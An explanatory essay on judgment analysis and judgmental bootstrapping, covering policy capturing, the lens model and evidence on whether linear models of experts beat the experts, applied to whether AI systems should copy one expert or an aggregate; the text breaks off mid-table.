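# Should AI emulate one expert's judgment or an aggregate of experts?

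## What is an expert's judgment policy, and how is it captured?

Judgment analysis is the branch of psychology that models how people combine several pieces of information into one judgment. Doctors, loan officers, weather forecasters and admissions staff all make such judgments. AI systems increasingly make them too, often after training on the judgments of people who did the work before. When those people disagree, a developer can have the system copy one of them or some pooled version of several. Psychologists have studied similar choices since the 1960s, using regression equations where a developer would now use a language model. Their best-known result is that a simple equation fitted to an expert's judgments often predicts better than the expert.

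*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used a task that the psychologist Paul Meehl had set up about a decade earlier. Meehl gathered records from seven American hospitals and clinics for 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw the profiles without the diagnoses and placed each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

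Each of the 29 clinicians is a judge, a person whose judgments are studied or copied. The 11 scores are the cues, the information a judge can use. The recorded diagnosis is the criterion, the true state the judge is trying to identify, although here it is other clinicians' verdict rather than a direct view of the patient's condition. A judgment policy is the rule a judge uses to turn cues into a judgment. For example, a clinician might give one scale a lot of weight, another a little and a third none. Clinicians may never have put their policies into words, and two clinicians can have quite different ones.

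### Capturing a policy

Policy capturing recovers a judge's rule from the judgments they make. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) define the data as a set of judgments by a single judge on cases that differ in their cue values. The analyst then uses ordinary linear regression to predict the judgments from the cues. The regression weights are the captured policy, and the whole equation is the model of the judge.

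An invented example small enough to check by hand has one clinician rating eight patients, with only two cues, each either high or low.

| Patient | Schizophrenia scale | Paranoia scale | Clinician's rating | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | 10 | psychotic |
| 2 | high | high | 8 | psychotic |
| 3 | high | low | 8 | psychotic |
| 4 | high | low | 6 | neurotic |
| 5 | low | high | 6 | neurotic |
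| 6 | low | high | 4 | psychotic |
| 7 | low | low | 4 | neurotic |
| 8 | low | low | 2 | neurotic |

Every combination of cues occurs equally often, so each regression weight is just a difference between two averages. Patients high on the schizophrenia scale got an average rating of 8 and the others 4, a weight of 4. For the paranoia scale the averages are 7 and 5, a weight of 2. With high coded as 1 and low as 0, the model of this judge is:

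rating = 3 + 4 × schizophrenia + 2 × paranoia

The fit did not use the diagnoses. Patients 1 and 2 have identical cues, so the equation predicts a 9 for both, although the clinician rated one a 10 and the other an 8. Over all eight patients, the equation's predictions correlate 0.91 with the clinician's ratings.

Real studies need more cases and some checks. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes one in which Dhami and Ayton mailed 41 hypothetical bail cases to 81 British court judges. The cases varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. The researchers drew the cues from legal guidelines, interviews and observation of bail hearings. Seven of the cases were duplicates, included to show how often a judge decided the same case the same way, and seven were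 left out of the fitting to test the model on new cases. Testing on new cases matters because a regression with enough cues will fit almost any set of judgments. Kenneth Hammond, who brought these methods into clinical psychology, ran the same kind of test in 1955. Equations fitted to clinicians' judgments of 39 patients predicted their judgments of another 39 with a median correlation of 0.85.

Interpreting the regression weights is less safe than using the model's predictions, because cues usually correlate with one another and this can make the weights misleading. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gives an example in which the first cue correlates 0.40 with the judgments, the second does not correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The regression assigns the second cue a weight of −0.57, and would do so even if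 the judge had never seen it. Hoffman's remedy multiplies each weight by that cue's correlation with the judgments and divides by the share of variance explained, which reduces the second cue's weight to zero. But a judge who subtracted the second cue from the first would produce the same correlations and also get a zero, so the judgments alone cannot show whether the judge used the second cue. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing cases in which the cues vary independently, but the judge then sees combinations that seldom occur in practice.

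### "Paramorphic" models

Hoffman argued that even if the equation predicted the judgments almost perfectly, it would not reveal the judge's mental process. In his example, judgments that follow X + Y also follow √(X² + Y² + 2XY) for positive scores, because the two expressions are equal. Nobody could tell from the judgments which calculation the judge was doing, if either.

A paramorphic representation of a judge predicts what the judge will say about the next case without claiming to describe how the judge thinks. Hoffman took the term from mineralogy, where mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite because the two have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. The representation is like the formula, which is correct and useful but leaves out what distinguishes the two crystals.

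In one of Hoffman's own cases, a counselling psychologist, identified only as D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained at length how. D said that some scales counted only in pairs, and only when both scores were extreme. Hoffman turned this description into an equation, with product terms for the pairs and extra emphasis on extreme scores. Its results correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scales reached 0.91. D's own account was therefore no better a guide to the ratings than simple addition. This does not prove that D was adding up scores, since a weighted sum can closely match many rules that are more complicated, as long as higher scores generally push the judgment in the same direction.

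Asking experts for their weights is therefore a poor substitute for capturing them from their judgments, though the gap between the two depends partly on how the analyst measures each cue. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who first stated how much seven qualities of an AI response, including factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who said a quality mattered a lot did not favour responses that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, but they did favour responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Some apparent lack of self-knowledge may therefore be a mismatch between the cue the analyst recorded and the quality the person had in mind.

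The method also does not depend on regression. Hammond came to regret relying on it so heavily, and researchers have since captured policies with other kinds of rule, including some in which a single cue determines the judgment. The linear model remains the usual choice because it predicts well and comes with a simple piece of algebra.

### The lens model and its equation

The algebra is part of a model of judgment that Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, developed from an analogy by Fritz Heider. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues describe the cues as a lens between a person and the criterion, which the person cannot observe directly. In the environment, each cue has some real but imperfect relation to the criterion, and the judge gives each cue some weight. Judgments are accurate to the extent that these weights match the cues' relations to the criterion.

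Both sides can have a regression. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out, one equation predicts the judgments from the cues and the other predicts the criterion from the same cues. Tucker (1964), in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch*, gave the formula that ties them together:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

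Achievement, r_a, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion, or how accurate the judge is. The other terms account for it.

R_e, or predictability, is the highest correlation with the criterion that any weighted sum of the cues can achieve. It depends on the task, so it would be the same for any judge working on the same cases.

R_s, cognitive control, is the corresponding quantity for the judge, and measures how well a linear model predicts the judgments. It reflects how consistently the judge applies a rule, but imperfectly, because it also drops when the judge consistently applies a nonlinear rule. Asking for the same judgments twice helps separate inconsistency from nonlinearity. Hoffman did this with two people judging intelligence from nine cues. For the first, the linear model correlated 0.95 with the judgments, higher than the 0.88 between the person's own two rounds,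 so there was nothing left for a nonlinear rule to explain. For the second, the figures were 0.83 and 0.84, and the linear model left about 18% of the variance unexplained after allowing for unreliability.

G, called knowledge, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is 1 when the judge's weights are proportional to the best weights for predicting the criterion. It can also be high when the weights are not proportional, if the cues are so correlated that different weights give similar predictions.

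C, the residual correlation, is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if a judge's departures from the linear rule tend to go in the right direction. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that this may happen because the judge uses the cues in a valid nonlinear way or knows something that the researchers did not record. C averaged only 0.05 across the 259 task settings in their meta-analysis, but they entered zero wherever a paper reported no value, which pulls the average down.

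In the invented example, the best linear predictor of the diagnoses weights the two scales equally, while the clinician weights them two to one, so G is 0.95. R_e is 0.71 and R_s is 0.91. C is zero because, among patients with matching cues but different diagnoses, the clinician rated the psychotic patient higher once (patients 3 and 4) and lower once (patients 5 and 6). The product of G, R_e and R_s is 0.61, exactly the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses. For Goldberg's 29 real clinicians, the averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for R_e, 0.77 for R_s and 0.08 for C, and mean achievement was 0.28. The low R_e explains much of the low achievement, since even the best weighted sum of the 11 scores correlated only modestly with the diagnosis.

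We can't observe how a human judge gets from cues to a judgment, which is the paramorphic problem again. That process is easier to inspect in a language model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, extended the lens model to language models deciding whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, so the internal states contained information that the models didn't use properly when answering.

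### What an AI system could copy

Goldberg's study contains four different things that an AI system could take as its target:

- one judge's raw judgments, including the off days;
- the model of that judge, which applies the captured weights identically every time;
- the composite judge, the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient;
- the model of the composite judge, a regression fitted to those averages.

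In practice, pursuing the first target leads toward the second. A system trained on one clinician's raw ratings cannot predict random variation in new cases, so its predictions approach the systematic part of the ratings as it gets more data. Unlike a linear regression, it may also learn nonlinear parts of the clinician's rule.

If all the judges rate the same cases, the weights in the fourth target, the composite's model, are the averages of the weights in the individual models. In the invented example, the first clinician weights the scales 4 and 2. If a second clinician weights them 2 and 4, the composite's weights are 3 and 3, a policy that neither clinician holds.

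Whether that is a defect depends on whether the goal is accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is how well the output predicts the criterion, and fidelity is how well it reproduces the judgments, or the policy, of the expert it is meant to copy. In the example, the two standards rank the candidates in opposite order. The composite's model correlates 0.71 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.67 for the first clinician's own model, so it is more accurate. But it correlates 0.87 with the first clinician's ratings, compared with 0.91 for the clinician's own model, so it is less faithful. (The diagnoses were constructed to favour equal weights, so the example illustrates the distinction but is not evidence for averaging.) Tucker's equation includes both standards. R_s is the linear model's fidelity to its judge, and G multiplied by R_e is the same model's accuracy.

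Much current work on AI evaluators, language models that score items in place of a human judge, measures fidelity. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared personalized evaluators, which received one target expert's past scores, with aggregate evaluators, which received a mix of other experts' scores. Because success meant agreement with the target expert, an evaluator that improved on that expert's judgment would have scored lower. The study had no data on how the product ideas would have performed on the market. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which simulates individual evaluators, starts from the observation that an AI evaluator can match a group's consensus and still misrepresent every person in the group.

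Fidelity is often the only standard available. Dhami and Mumpower report that the most widely used version of the lens model has no criterion side. Sometimes the outcome arrives too late or would be unethical to obtain, as when the cases are hypothetical or a court has jailed the defendant, so no one can observe how the defendant would have behaved on bail. In other tasks, no correct answer exists.

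Fidelity can mean matching the decisions or matching the weights behind them. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, captured a bank's policy from its past credit ratings and compared it with the policies of five language models given the same applicants. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants good risks and GPT-5.4-mini 68%, yet they agreed with the bank's ratings at similar rates, 52.5% and 48.3%, both close to chance. Counting only matching decisions would have made two very different policies look alike. A system that copied the bank's policy faithfully would also copy some uncomfortable weights. The policy relied on an applicant's sex and marital status about as much as on length of employment, and on foreign-worker status only slightly less.

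## Does a linear model of an expert predict better than the expert?

A linear model of an expert usually predicts slightly better than the expert, with some clear exceptions. In the invented example of the eight patients, the model of the clinician correlated 0.67 with the diagnoses, while the clinician's own ratings correlated 0.61. Psychologists use the term "judgmental bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a model of that judge. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits the name to the psychologist Robyn Dawes. The name refers to lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps and is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping.

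Bootstrapping is meant for situations in which nobody has good records of outcomes. Where such records exist, an analyst can leave out the expert and fit a regression to the outcomes. Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges how likely each caller is to attempt suicide but only occasionally learns what happened. Suppose those judgments correlate 0.40 with the truth. The psychologist is sometimes tired, bored or ill, and so gives different ratings to callers who present identical information. This random variation can only lower accuracy, so removing it should raise the correlation, even without collecting outcomes.

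### Goldberg's condition

Goldberg derived the exact condition under which the model wins from Tucker's equation for achievement:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Now put the model in the judge's place. Its predictions are an exact weighted sum of the cues, so its R_s is 1. That makes √(1 − R_s²) zero, and the whole second term disappears. G and R_e stay as they were, because the weights and the task have not changed. The model's validity, r_m, which is its correlation with the criterion, is therefore:

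r_m = G R_e

Subtracting the judge's achievement gives the model's advantage:

r_m − r_a = G R_e (1 − R_s) − C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The model discards everything in the judgments that a weighted sum of the cues cannot reproduce. The G term is the gain from discarding noise, and the C term is the loss if some of the discarded material was valid. In the invented example, C is zero, so there is no loss, and the gain is 0.67 × 0.09, or 0.06.

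The model discards any nonlinear rule that a judge applies consistently, as well as the judge's inconsistency, and both lower R_s. If the nonlinear rule tracks the criterion no better than a weighted sum does, C is zero and dropping the rule helps as much as dropping the effects of tiredness. An early laboratory study by Yntema and Torgerson shows that this can happen even when the truth is nonlinear. Six people spent 11 days learning to judge the "worth" of ellipses, which rose nonlinearly with size, thinness and brownness. Armstrong reports that on the twelfth day their judgments correlated 0.84 on average with the true worth, while linear models of their judgments correlated 0.89.

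If the judge's linear rule has some validity, the judge can beat the model only if C is positive. How large C must be depends heavily on R_s. As a judge becomes more consistent, the model's gain from removing inconsistency shrinks faster than its loss from leaving out the judge's extra knowledge, so the judge needs a smaller C to match the model. With the average G and R_e of Goldberg's clinicians, a judge with an R_s of 0.77 needs a C of about 0.13, while a judge with an R_s of 0.95 needs only 0.06. When a judge is that consistent, however, the judge and the model can't differ much in accuracy.

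A positive C can come from valid nonlinear use of the cues or from unrecorded information, and the source affects what kind of model to build. A more flexible model than a linear regression, such as a neural network, could learn the nonlinear use of the cues if it had enough judgments to learn from. But if a clinician's rating reflects something in the patient's manner and the model receives only test scores, making the model more flexible won't recover that information.

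### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Telling psychotic from neurotic patients looked hard for a linear model. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed the difference lay in the pattern formed by the MMPI scales together, so simply adding up scores ought to work badly.

The linear models predicted slightly better than the clinicians did. Over all 861 patients, the typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model, built from the same 11 scales, correlated 0.31. We can check the formula using the averages Goldberg reports. G is 0.68, R_e is 0.46 and 1 − R_s is 0.23, so the gain from discarding noise is 0.072. C is 0.08 and the two square roots are 0.89 and 0.64, so the loss of valid knowledge is 0.046. The difference is 0.026, slightly below the reported 0.028 because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people. The clinicians had some knowledge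 that the linear models missed, and losing it cancelled more than half of the gain from discarding noise.

Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the clinician they came from, three tied to two decimal places, and one was worse by 0.01. The largest improvements were 0.07. One was for the third-ranked clinician, whose model reached 0.43 and was more accurate than the top-ranked clinician's model. Bootstrapping made the clinicians' rules more consistent but did not correct them, and the typical model was still far below the 0.46 of the best possible weighted sum.

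These comparisons tested each model on the same patients whose ratings were used to build it. Goldberg then built the models from part of the data and compared clinician and model on the remaining patients.

| Patients used to build each model | Patients used to test it | Models that beat their clinician | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 | the same 861 | 86% | 0.03 |
| 430 | 431 | 86% | 0.03 |
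| 215 | 646 | 79% | 0.02 |
| 123 | 738 | 79% | 0.02 |
| 86 | 775 | 72% | 0.02 |

The models' advantage over the clinicians shrinks slowly as the models are built from fewer patients, and it remains with 86 patients and 11 scales. It nearly disappeared in a harder test on the 200 patients from one clinic, where the clinicians had been most accurate. All 29 models beat their clinicians when built from all 200 patients, but only 62% did when built from 33, with an average gain of 0.01. A regression that estimates 11 weights from 33 ratings will get many of them badly wrong.

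Results also varied between the seven clinics. The typical model was more accurate than the typical clinician at five clinics and about equally accurate at another. At the remaining clinic, which had 181 patients, the model did worse by 0.067. The clinicians' weights there were a poor match for the best ones (G was 0.24), but their departures from their own linear rules were unusually informative (C was 0.19). For that clinic, the formula gives a gain of 0.03 and a loss of 0.10. The model's largest advantage, 0.104, was at the smallest clinic, where C was −0.16, meaning that the clinicians' departures from their linear rules tended to make them less accurate. That clinic had only 42 patients, too few to rely on heavily.

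Goldberg also argued that a model that only ties with its expert may still be the better choice, because it frees the expert to do other work. An expert would have to be substantially more accurate than the model to justify the expense, and none of the 29 experts was.

### What happened in other studies

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the algebra with data from many studies to learn how general the result was, and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". This led to the bold practical advice to use the model without checking when the criterion is missing or vague, and to expect better predictions.

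Like Camerer, later meta-analyses found that models of judges predict better than the judges on average. Karelaia and Hogarth reported a mean achievement of 0.55 and a mean validity of 0.64 for the judges' models. These figures come from their 2007 working paper, which covers 259 task settings from 78 papers; the 2008 journal version covers 249 settings from 86 papers. The average gain of 0.09 is three times Goldberg's, but most of the settings were unlike a clinic. About four-fifths were laboratory studies, often with two or three cues and a criterion constructed by the experimenter, and in most of them people practised the task over many trials. In such artificial tasks, there may be nothing for a judge to know beyond the cues, so little is lost by replacing the judge with a model.

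The handling of missing values may also have helped the model. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for unreported values of C, and sometimes used the lens model equation to calculate other figures that a paper had left out. If they calculated a missing G this way, the model was bound to come out ahead, because when C is zero in the equation, a judge with positive achievement cannot outperform the model.

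Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn, reasoning that decision-makers outside the laboratory seldom get either. The remaining 35 studies covered 52 tasks and 1,110 individual models. The average gain from using the model was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. Kaufmann and Wittmann count the model as better on 42 of the 52 tasks, but their task-by-task results, to two decimal places, show it better on 35, tied on 6 and worse on 11.

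Two of the gains, 0.73 and 0.67, are hard to believe. Both come from the same eight students, who were predicting other students' scores on an attitude scale. Kaufmann and Wittmann note that Camerer had put the figure for that study at 0.08. Leaving the study out lowers the overall average only to 0.06, so the general conclusion does not depend on it.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also estimated the gain after correcting for measurement error and similar distortions. It rose to 0.23 on the 44 tasks with enough information to make the correction. The corrected figure matters more to a theorist than to someone deciding whether to use a model, who has to work with cues and outcomes as people actually measure them.

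### Studies in which the judge won

Linear models fell furthest short of the judges they modeled in a 1963 study by Grebstein. Ten clinicians of varying experience and five students estimated people's IQs from summaries of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The models were less accurate than the judges by 0.14 to 0.19. Goldberg's condition implies that these judges departed from their linear rules in ways that made their estimates more accurate. Expertise does not seem to be the reason, since the students had the largest advantage over their models. Chance may be part of the reason. There were only 30 profiles, and everyone judged the same ones, so averaging over judges would not remove a coincidence in the profiles.

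Two reviews disagree about a study by Roose and Doherty, in which 16 managers at a life insurance company predicted which sales agents would succeed. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the model as 0.08 less accurate than the managers, while Armstrong reports a small gain and calls it negligible. The reviewers may have used different comparisons, because the study used 200 agents to build the models and 160 to test them, and cut the number of cues from 64 to five. Armstrong objects to the use of stepwise regression to make that cut, because the method selects cues based on the data and can easily select the wrong ones. In both reviews, modelling these managers improved accuracy little or not at all.

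The model was also 0.06 less accurate than six experienced polygraph interpreters at judging whether people had lied about a theft, and 0.05 less accurate than 40 general practitioners at deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant. The study of general practitioners measured accuracy by agreement with the opinion of an expert on the prescribing guidelines.

In a much larger study, Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman compared Israeli military interviewers' ratings of how likely 26,197 male conscripts were to succeed with the men's disciplinary records over three years. The interviewers' overall ratings correlated 0.230 with the records, and the models of the interviewers correlated 0.216. To predict better than their models, the interviewers needed valid knowledge outside the linear rule, and a person who has just talked with a conscript could easily know something that six recorded scores leave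 out. Armstrong instead argues that the interviewers gave credit for independence, which has no obvious connection with discipline, and that the models applied this mistake consistently. But the interviewers made the same mistake, so it should have lowered both correlations. A wrong weight reduces G and leaves the model with less to gain, but it cannot by itself make the judge more accurate than the model.

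A linear model of an expert can do badly because the analyst measured the cues on an unsuitable scale, as happened in one well-known study. Libby had 43 bank loan officers use five financial measures to predict which of 60 large companies would go bankrupt, and found that only 23% of the linear models of the officers beat their loan officer. Goldberg reanalysed the data in 1976. Some of the measures were severely skewed, with a few companies far from the rest, and such extreme values can distort a linear regression. After Goldberg transformed the measures to reduce the skew, 72% of the models beat their loan officer.

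### Conditions that shrink the gain

Karelaia and Hogarth compared the model's average advantage across different kinds of task and judge. It was positive in every category but close to zero for experts.

| Kind of judge or task | Settings | Residual correlation (C) | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
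| Unrelated cues | 106 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Somewhat redundant cues | 78 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Highly redundant cues | 25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cues given to the judge | 211 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cues the judge must infer | 40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The linear model's advantage is smallest where C is largest, as Goldberg's condition implies. Experts were about as consistent as novices on average, so modeling them removed about as much noise, but the models of experts also left out more valid information.

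Cues are redundant when they overlap, as two tests of the same ability do. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people can then substitute one cue for another. A judge who relies on the first test today and the second tomorrow is inconsistent but will reach much the same answer, so making the weights constant helps less.

In some tasks judges have to infer the cues themselves, as when a doctor reading a scan must first decide what it shows. Karelaia and Hogarth think that good judgment in such tasks may depend largely on reading the cues, however well the judge combines them. Judges in these tasks may also have noticed things that the researchers didn't code. In two regressions that controlled for C, the judge's consistency and the task's predictability, expertise and inferred cues were still associated with a smaller advantage for the model over the judge. Cue redundancy was also associated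 with a smaller advantage, but in only one of the regressions.

The finding about expertise matters most to anyone who wants to copy a good expert, but it is uncertain. Kaufmann and Wittmann's uncorrected results support it, with an average gain of 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, but after their corrections experts gained more than novices, 0.22 against 0.17. The experts and novices in these studies also mostly did different tasks. Two of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected did give both groups the same tasks. In Grebstein's study, the models predicted less accurately than both the clinicians and the students. In the other, the gain was zero for all four kinds of weather forecast studied. Karelaia and Hogarth cite the weather study as an example of extraordinarily accurate judgment, which would leave a model little to improve.

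One obvious weakness of a fixed model is that it misses rare facts that should override everything else, which Meehl called broken-leg cues. A model that predicts races from horses' past performance will pick a horse with a broken leg, but a person at the track will not. Armstrong notes that no researcher has found this to be a serious problem for bootstrapping, but most of these studies could not have detected it, because the judges worked from written profiles that contained the same cues as the model.

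### Tests on new cases

Karelaia and Hogarth say that only a test on new cases can settle whether a model is valid, and their own averages do not come from such tests. Fitting and testing on the same cases favours the model whenever the judge knows something that the cues do not contain. Suppose a clinician correctly rates a few patients higher because of something in their manner. If those patients also happen to score high on one scale, the regression will give that scale extra weight because of the clinician's insight. The extra weight improves the model's predictions for these patients, but the coincidence will not recur in the next group.

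Armstrong gives the number of cases used to build and to test the model in 11 comparisons. The model won eight, tied two and lost one. In five of the 11, including the ellipses and the reanalysed bankruptcy predictions, the researchers tested the model on the same cases they had used to build it. Another of the five is by Wiggins and Kohen, who asked 98 psychology students to predict the first-year grades of 110 people entering graduate school. All 98 models predicted the grades better than the students they were based on.

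Some of the tests on separate samples are less independent than they seem. Dougherty, Ebert and Callender modelled three job interviewers from their ratings of 120 applicants and tested the models on 57 people, but those 57 appear to be the applicants the company hired from the same 120. In a study of admissions to a doctoral programme, Dawes built the model from 384 applicants and tested it on only 19 students.

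That leaves three clear tests on new cases. Goldberg's is by far the strongest. Roose and Doherty's gave a negligible gain or a loss, depending on the reviewer. In the third, Ebert and Kruse modelled five securities analysts from their forecasts for 20 securities and compared the models with the analysts on 15 others. The models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons, which is surprising because the researchers had 22 possible cues and only 20 cases for fitting each model.

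The evidence for a gain on new cases therefore rests on fewer studies than the meta-analyses suggest, and the typical gain in the best of them is 0.02 or 0.03. That is too small to matter for many purposes, but it is still useful in situations like Goldberg's, where there are no outcomes to learn from and the model takes almost no effort to run.

### Errors, costs and unfamiliar populations

Nearly all of these results are correlations, which show whether a judge puts cases in roughly the right order and spacing but are unaffected by any constant bias. Forecasts that are always ten degrees too high can still correlate perfectly with the temperature. A few studies have measured errors or costs instead, and the model tends to do better in those too. When 13 managers forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, models of the managers reduced the average error by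 6.4%, and the models' largest errors were 80% as large as the managers'. The researchers had again built the models from the same forecasts they tested them on. In a simulated factory, Moskowitz had 86 managers make production and staffing decisions to keep costs down, and no manager did better than the model of that manager.

The largest recent experiment also measured errors. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how to make predictions for a population with no outcome data, such as the sales of a chain's first shop in a new country. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half the participants could first look at a temperature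 curve for an American city of their choice. Nobody received feedback.

Hardy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve across the months to each set of 12 estimates and used the curve in place of the estimates. This reduced the average error by about 5% in both groups. The reduction was 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for people working unaided, whose error was 16.1 degrees, and 0.63 degrees for people who had seen an American curve, whose error was 12.7. The benefit was greatest for cities in the southern hemisphere, and there was no clear benefit for American cities. Seeing an American curve, by contrast, helped most with American cities and least with southern ones.

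Unlike Goldberg's models, these curves have a shape that the researchers chose because they already knew that temperatures rise and fall smoothly over a year. Fitting a curve therefore corrected estimates that jumped about from month to month, but it would not correct someone who thought that July was the hottest month in Sydney. Hardy and colleagues also tested each curve on the 12 estimates it came from. A simpler method partly answers the worry about this reuse, because it left out the estimate being tested. It replaced each month's estimate with the average of that person's estimates for the months before and after, and it worked about as well.

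The unfamiliar population in this experiment was new to the participants and to the American temperature model. Hardy and colleagues fitted a new curve to each person's estimates for each city, and never applied a curve from one city to another. Goldberg didn't test on a separate population either, since he split the pooled patients by counting through the list instead of holding back a whole clinic. A developer who models an expert in one hospital and installs the model in another is assuming that the expert's rule suits the new patients as well as the old ones, which neither study tested.

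## How much expert error is inconsistency, and how much is a wrong rule?

A model of a judge applies the judge's rule consistently but doesn't correct it, so it helps more when the judge's errors come from inconsistency than when they come from a wrong rule. Across all the settings in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, inconsistency and wrong rules reduced judges' accuracy by about the same amount. Among experts, wrong rules reduced accuracy far more than inconsistency did, though this seems to be partly because experts work on harder tasks.

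### Knowing a rule and applying it

In *Cognitive Control* (1972), Kenneth Hammond and David Summers distinguished inconsistency from using a wrong rule. They argued that a person making a judgment must both know how the cues relate to the outcome being judged and control how they apply that knowledge, and that they can have the knowledge without the control. For example, a loan officer may know that income should count twice as much as length of employment, but give it three times the weight on Monday and equal weight on Tuesday.

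Tucker's equation has a separate term for each fault. G mainly reflects the rule, because the fitted weights average over many cases and day-to-day differences largely cancel out. R_s reflects control, or how consistently the clinician applies the rule, whether or not the rule is good. In the invented eight-patient example, a clinician who always used the paranoia scale alone would have an R_s of 1 but a G of only 0.71. A clinician who weighted the two scales equally on average, but whose ratings also varied at random, would have a G near 1 and a lower R_s.

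The evidence for the distinction came largely from learning experiments. In the usual design, a participant predicts the criterion in many cases, each time from a few cues that are only partly reliable. Deane, Hammond and Summers reported experiments of this kind in *Acquisition and Application of Knowledge in Complex Inference Tasks* (1972). Participants who learned from the experimenters how the cues related to the criterion came close to the right rule but still applied it inconsistently, which lack of knowledge could not explain.

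When cues are unreliable, even the best rule gets many cases wrong, so people who see the right answer after each prediction and adjust their rule after every miss become less consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth cite a 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane as evidence that this kind of feedback may hold learning back. In their own analysis of 163 settings with measurements before and after practice, they found no sign that either this feedback or showing people the weights they had been using helped. Information about the true relations between cues and criterion did help. They multiplied knowledge (G) and control (R_s) into a single score, so the analysis doesn't show whether people gained one or the other. But both were higher on average in settings that allowed practice (0.85 versus 0.70 elsewhere for G, and 0.82 versus 0.77 for R_s).

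The two faults are distinct but tend to occur together. G and R_s correlated 0.42 across the 259 settings, which Karelaia and Hogarth take to mean that people with better rules are also more consistent. However, each data point averages a group of people doing one task, so differences in task difficulty could produce the same correlation.

### What each fault costs

Karelaia and Hogarth's averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. In Tucker's equation, they give an achievement of:

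0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.53

Perfect control would raise achievement from 0.53 to the validity of the judge's model, which is 0.81 × 0.79, or 0.64. With perfect knowledge and the original control, G would be 1 and achievement would be 0.79 × 0.80 plus the unchanged second term of 0.02, or 0.65. Correcting inconsistency therefore gains 0.11, and correcting the rule gains 0.12. Correcting both would raise achievement to 0.79, the most that any weighted sum of these cues could reach. This combined gain of 0.26 is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains because a better rule raises achievement more when the judge applies it consistently.

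These figures are approximate, because multiplying averages does not give the average of the products. The actual mean achievement, for example, was 0.55, not 0.53. More importantly, the average G does not represent the typical setting well. The median was 0.91, so a minority of settings with very poor rules pulled the mean down. If G were 0.91 and everything else stayed the same, achievement would be 0.59. Perfect control would raise it to 0.72 and perfect knowledge only to 0.65, so inconsistency would reduce achievement by more than twice as much as the wrong rule.

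A developer can remove inconsistency using only the judge's past judgments, but correcting the rule requires outcomes or some other source of better weights. Copying one judge can therefore raise accuracy to about 0.64 in the average setting, but it keeps every error in the judge's rule.

Which fault looks larger can also depend on how researchers measure error. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, asked 109 people recruited online to predict the runs a baseball pitcher would allow and the values of used cars. They measured the error from a wrong rule as the average gap, in runs or dollars, between the predictions of the person's equation and those of the best equation, and inconsistency as the gap between the person's predictions and those of their own equation. When people valued cars from two cues, the wrong rule accounted for $3,638 of error and inconsistency for $1,530. Analyzing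 the same predictions with correlations reversed the order, with scores of 0.10 for the wrong rule and 0.38 for inconsistency. Across four versions of the tasks, the wrong rule was always the larger fault in runs or dollars, but inconsistency was larger in three of them when measured by correlations.

The two measures differ because correlations ignore constant bias. Someone who values every car $3,000 too high can have a G of 1, but the gap in dollars includes the overvaluation as part of the error from a wrong rule. The gap in dollars matters more if an AI system has to state a price, and the correlation if it only has to rank the cars.

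### Experts are more consistent, but their rules are no better

The balance between inconsistency and wrong rules changes when the judges are experts. Each row of this table comes from putting one group's averages into Tucker's equation.

| Judges | Achievement | With perfect control | With perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
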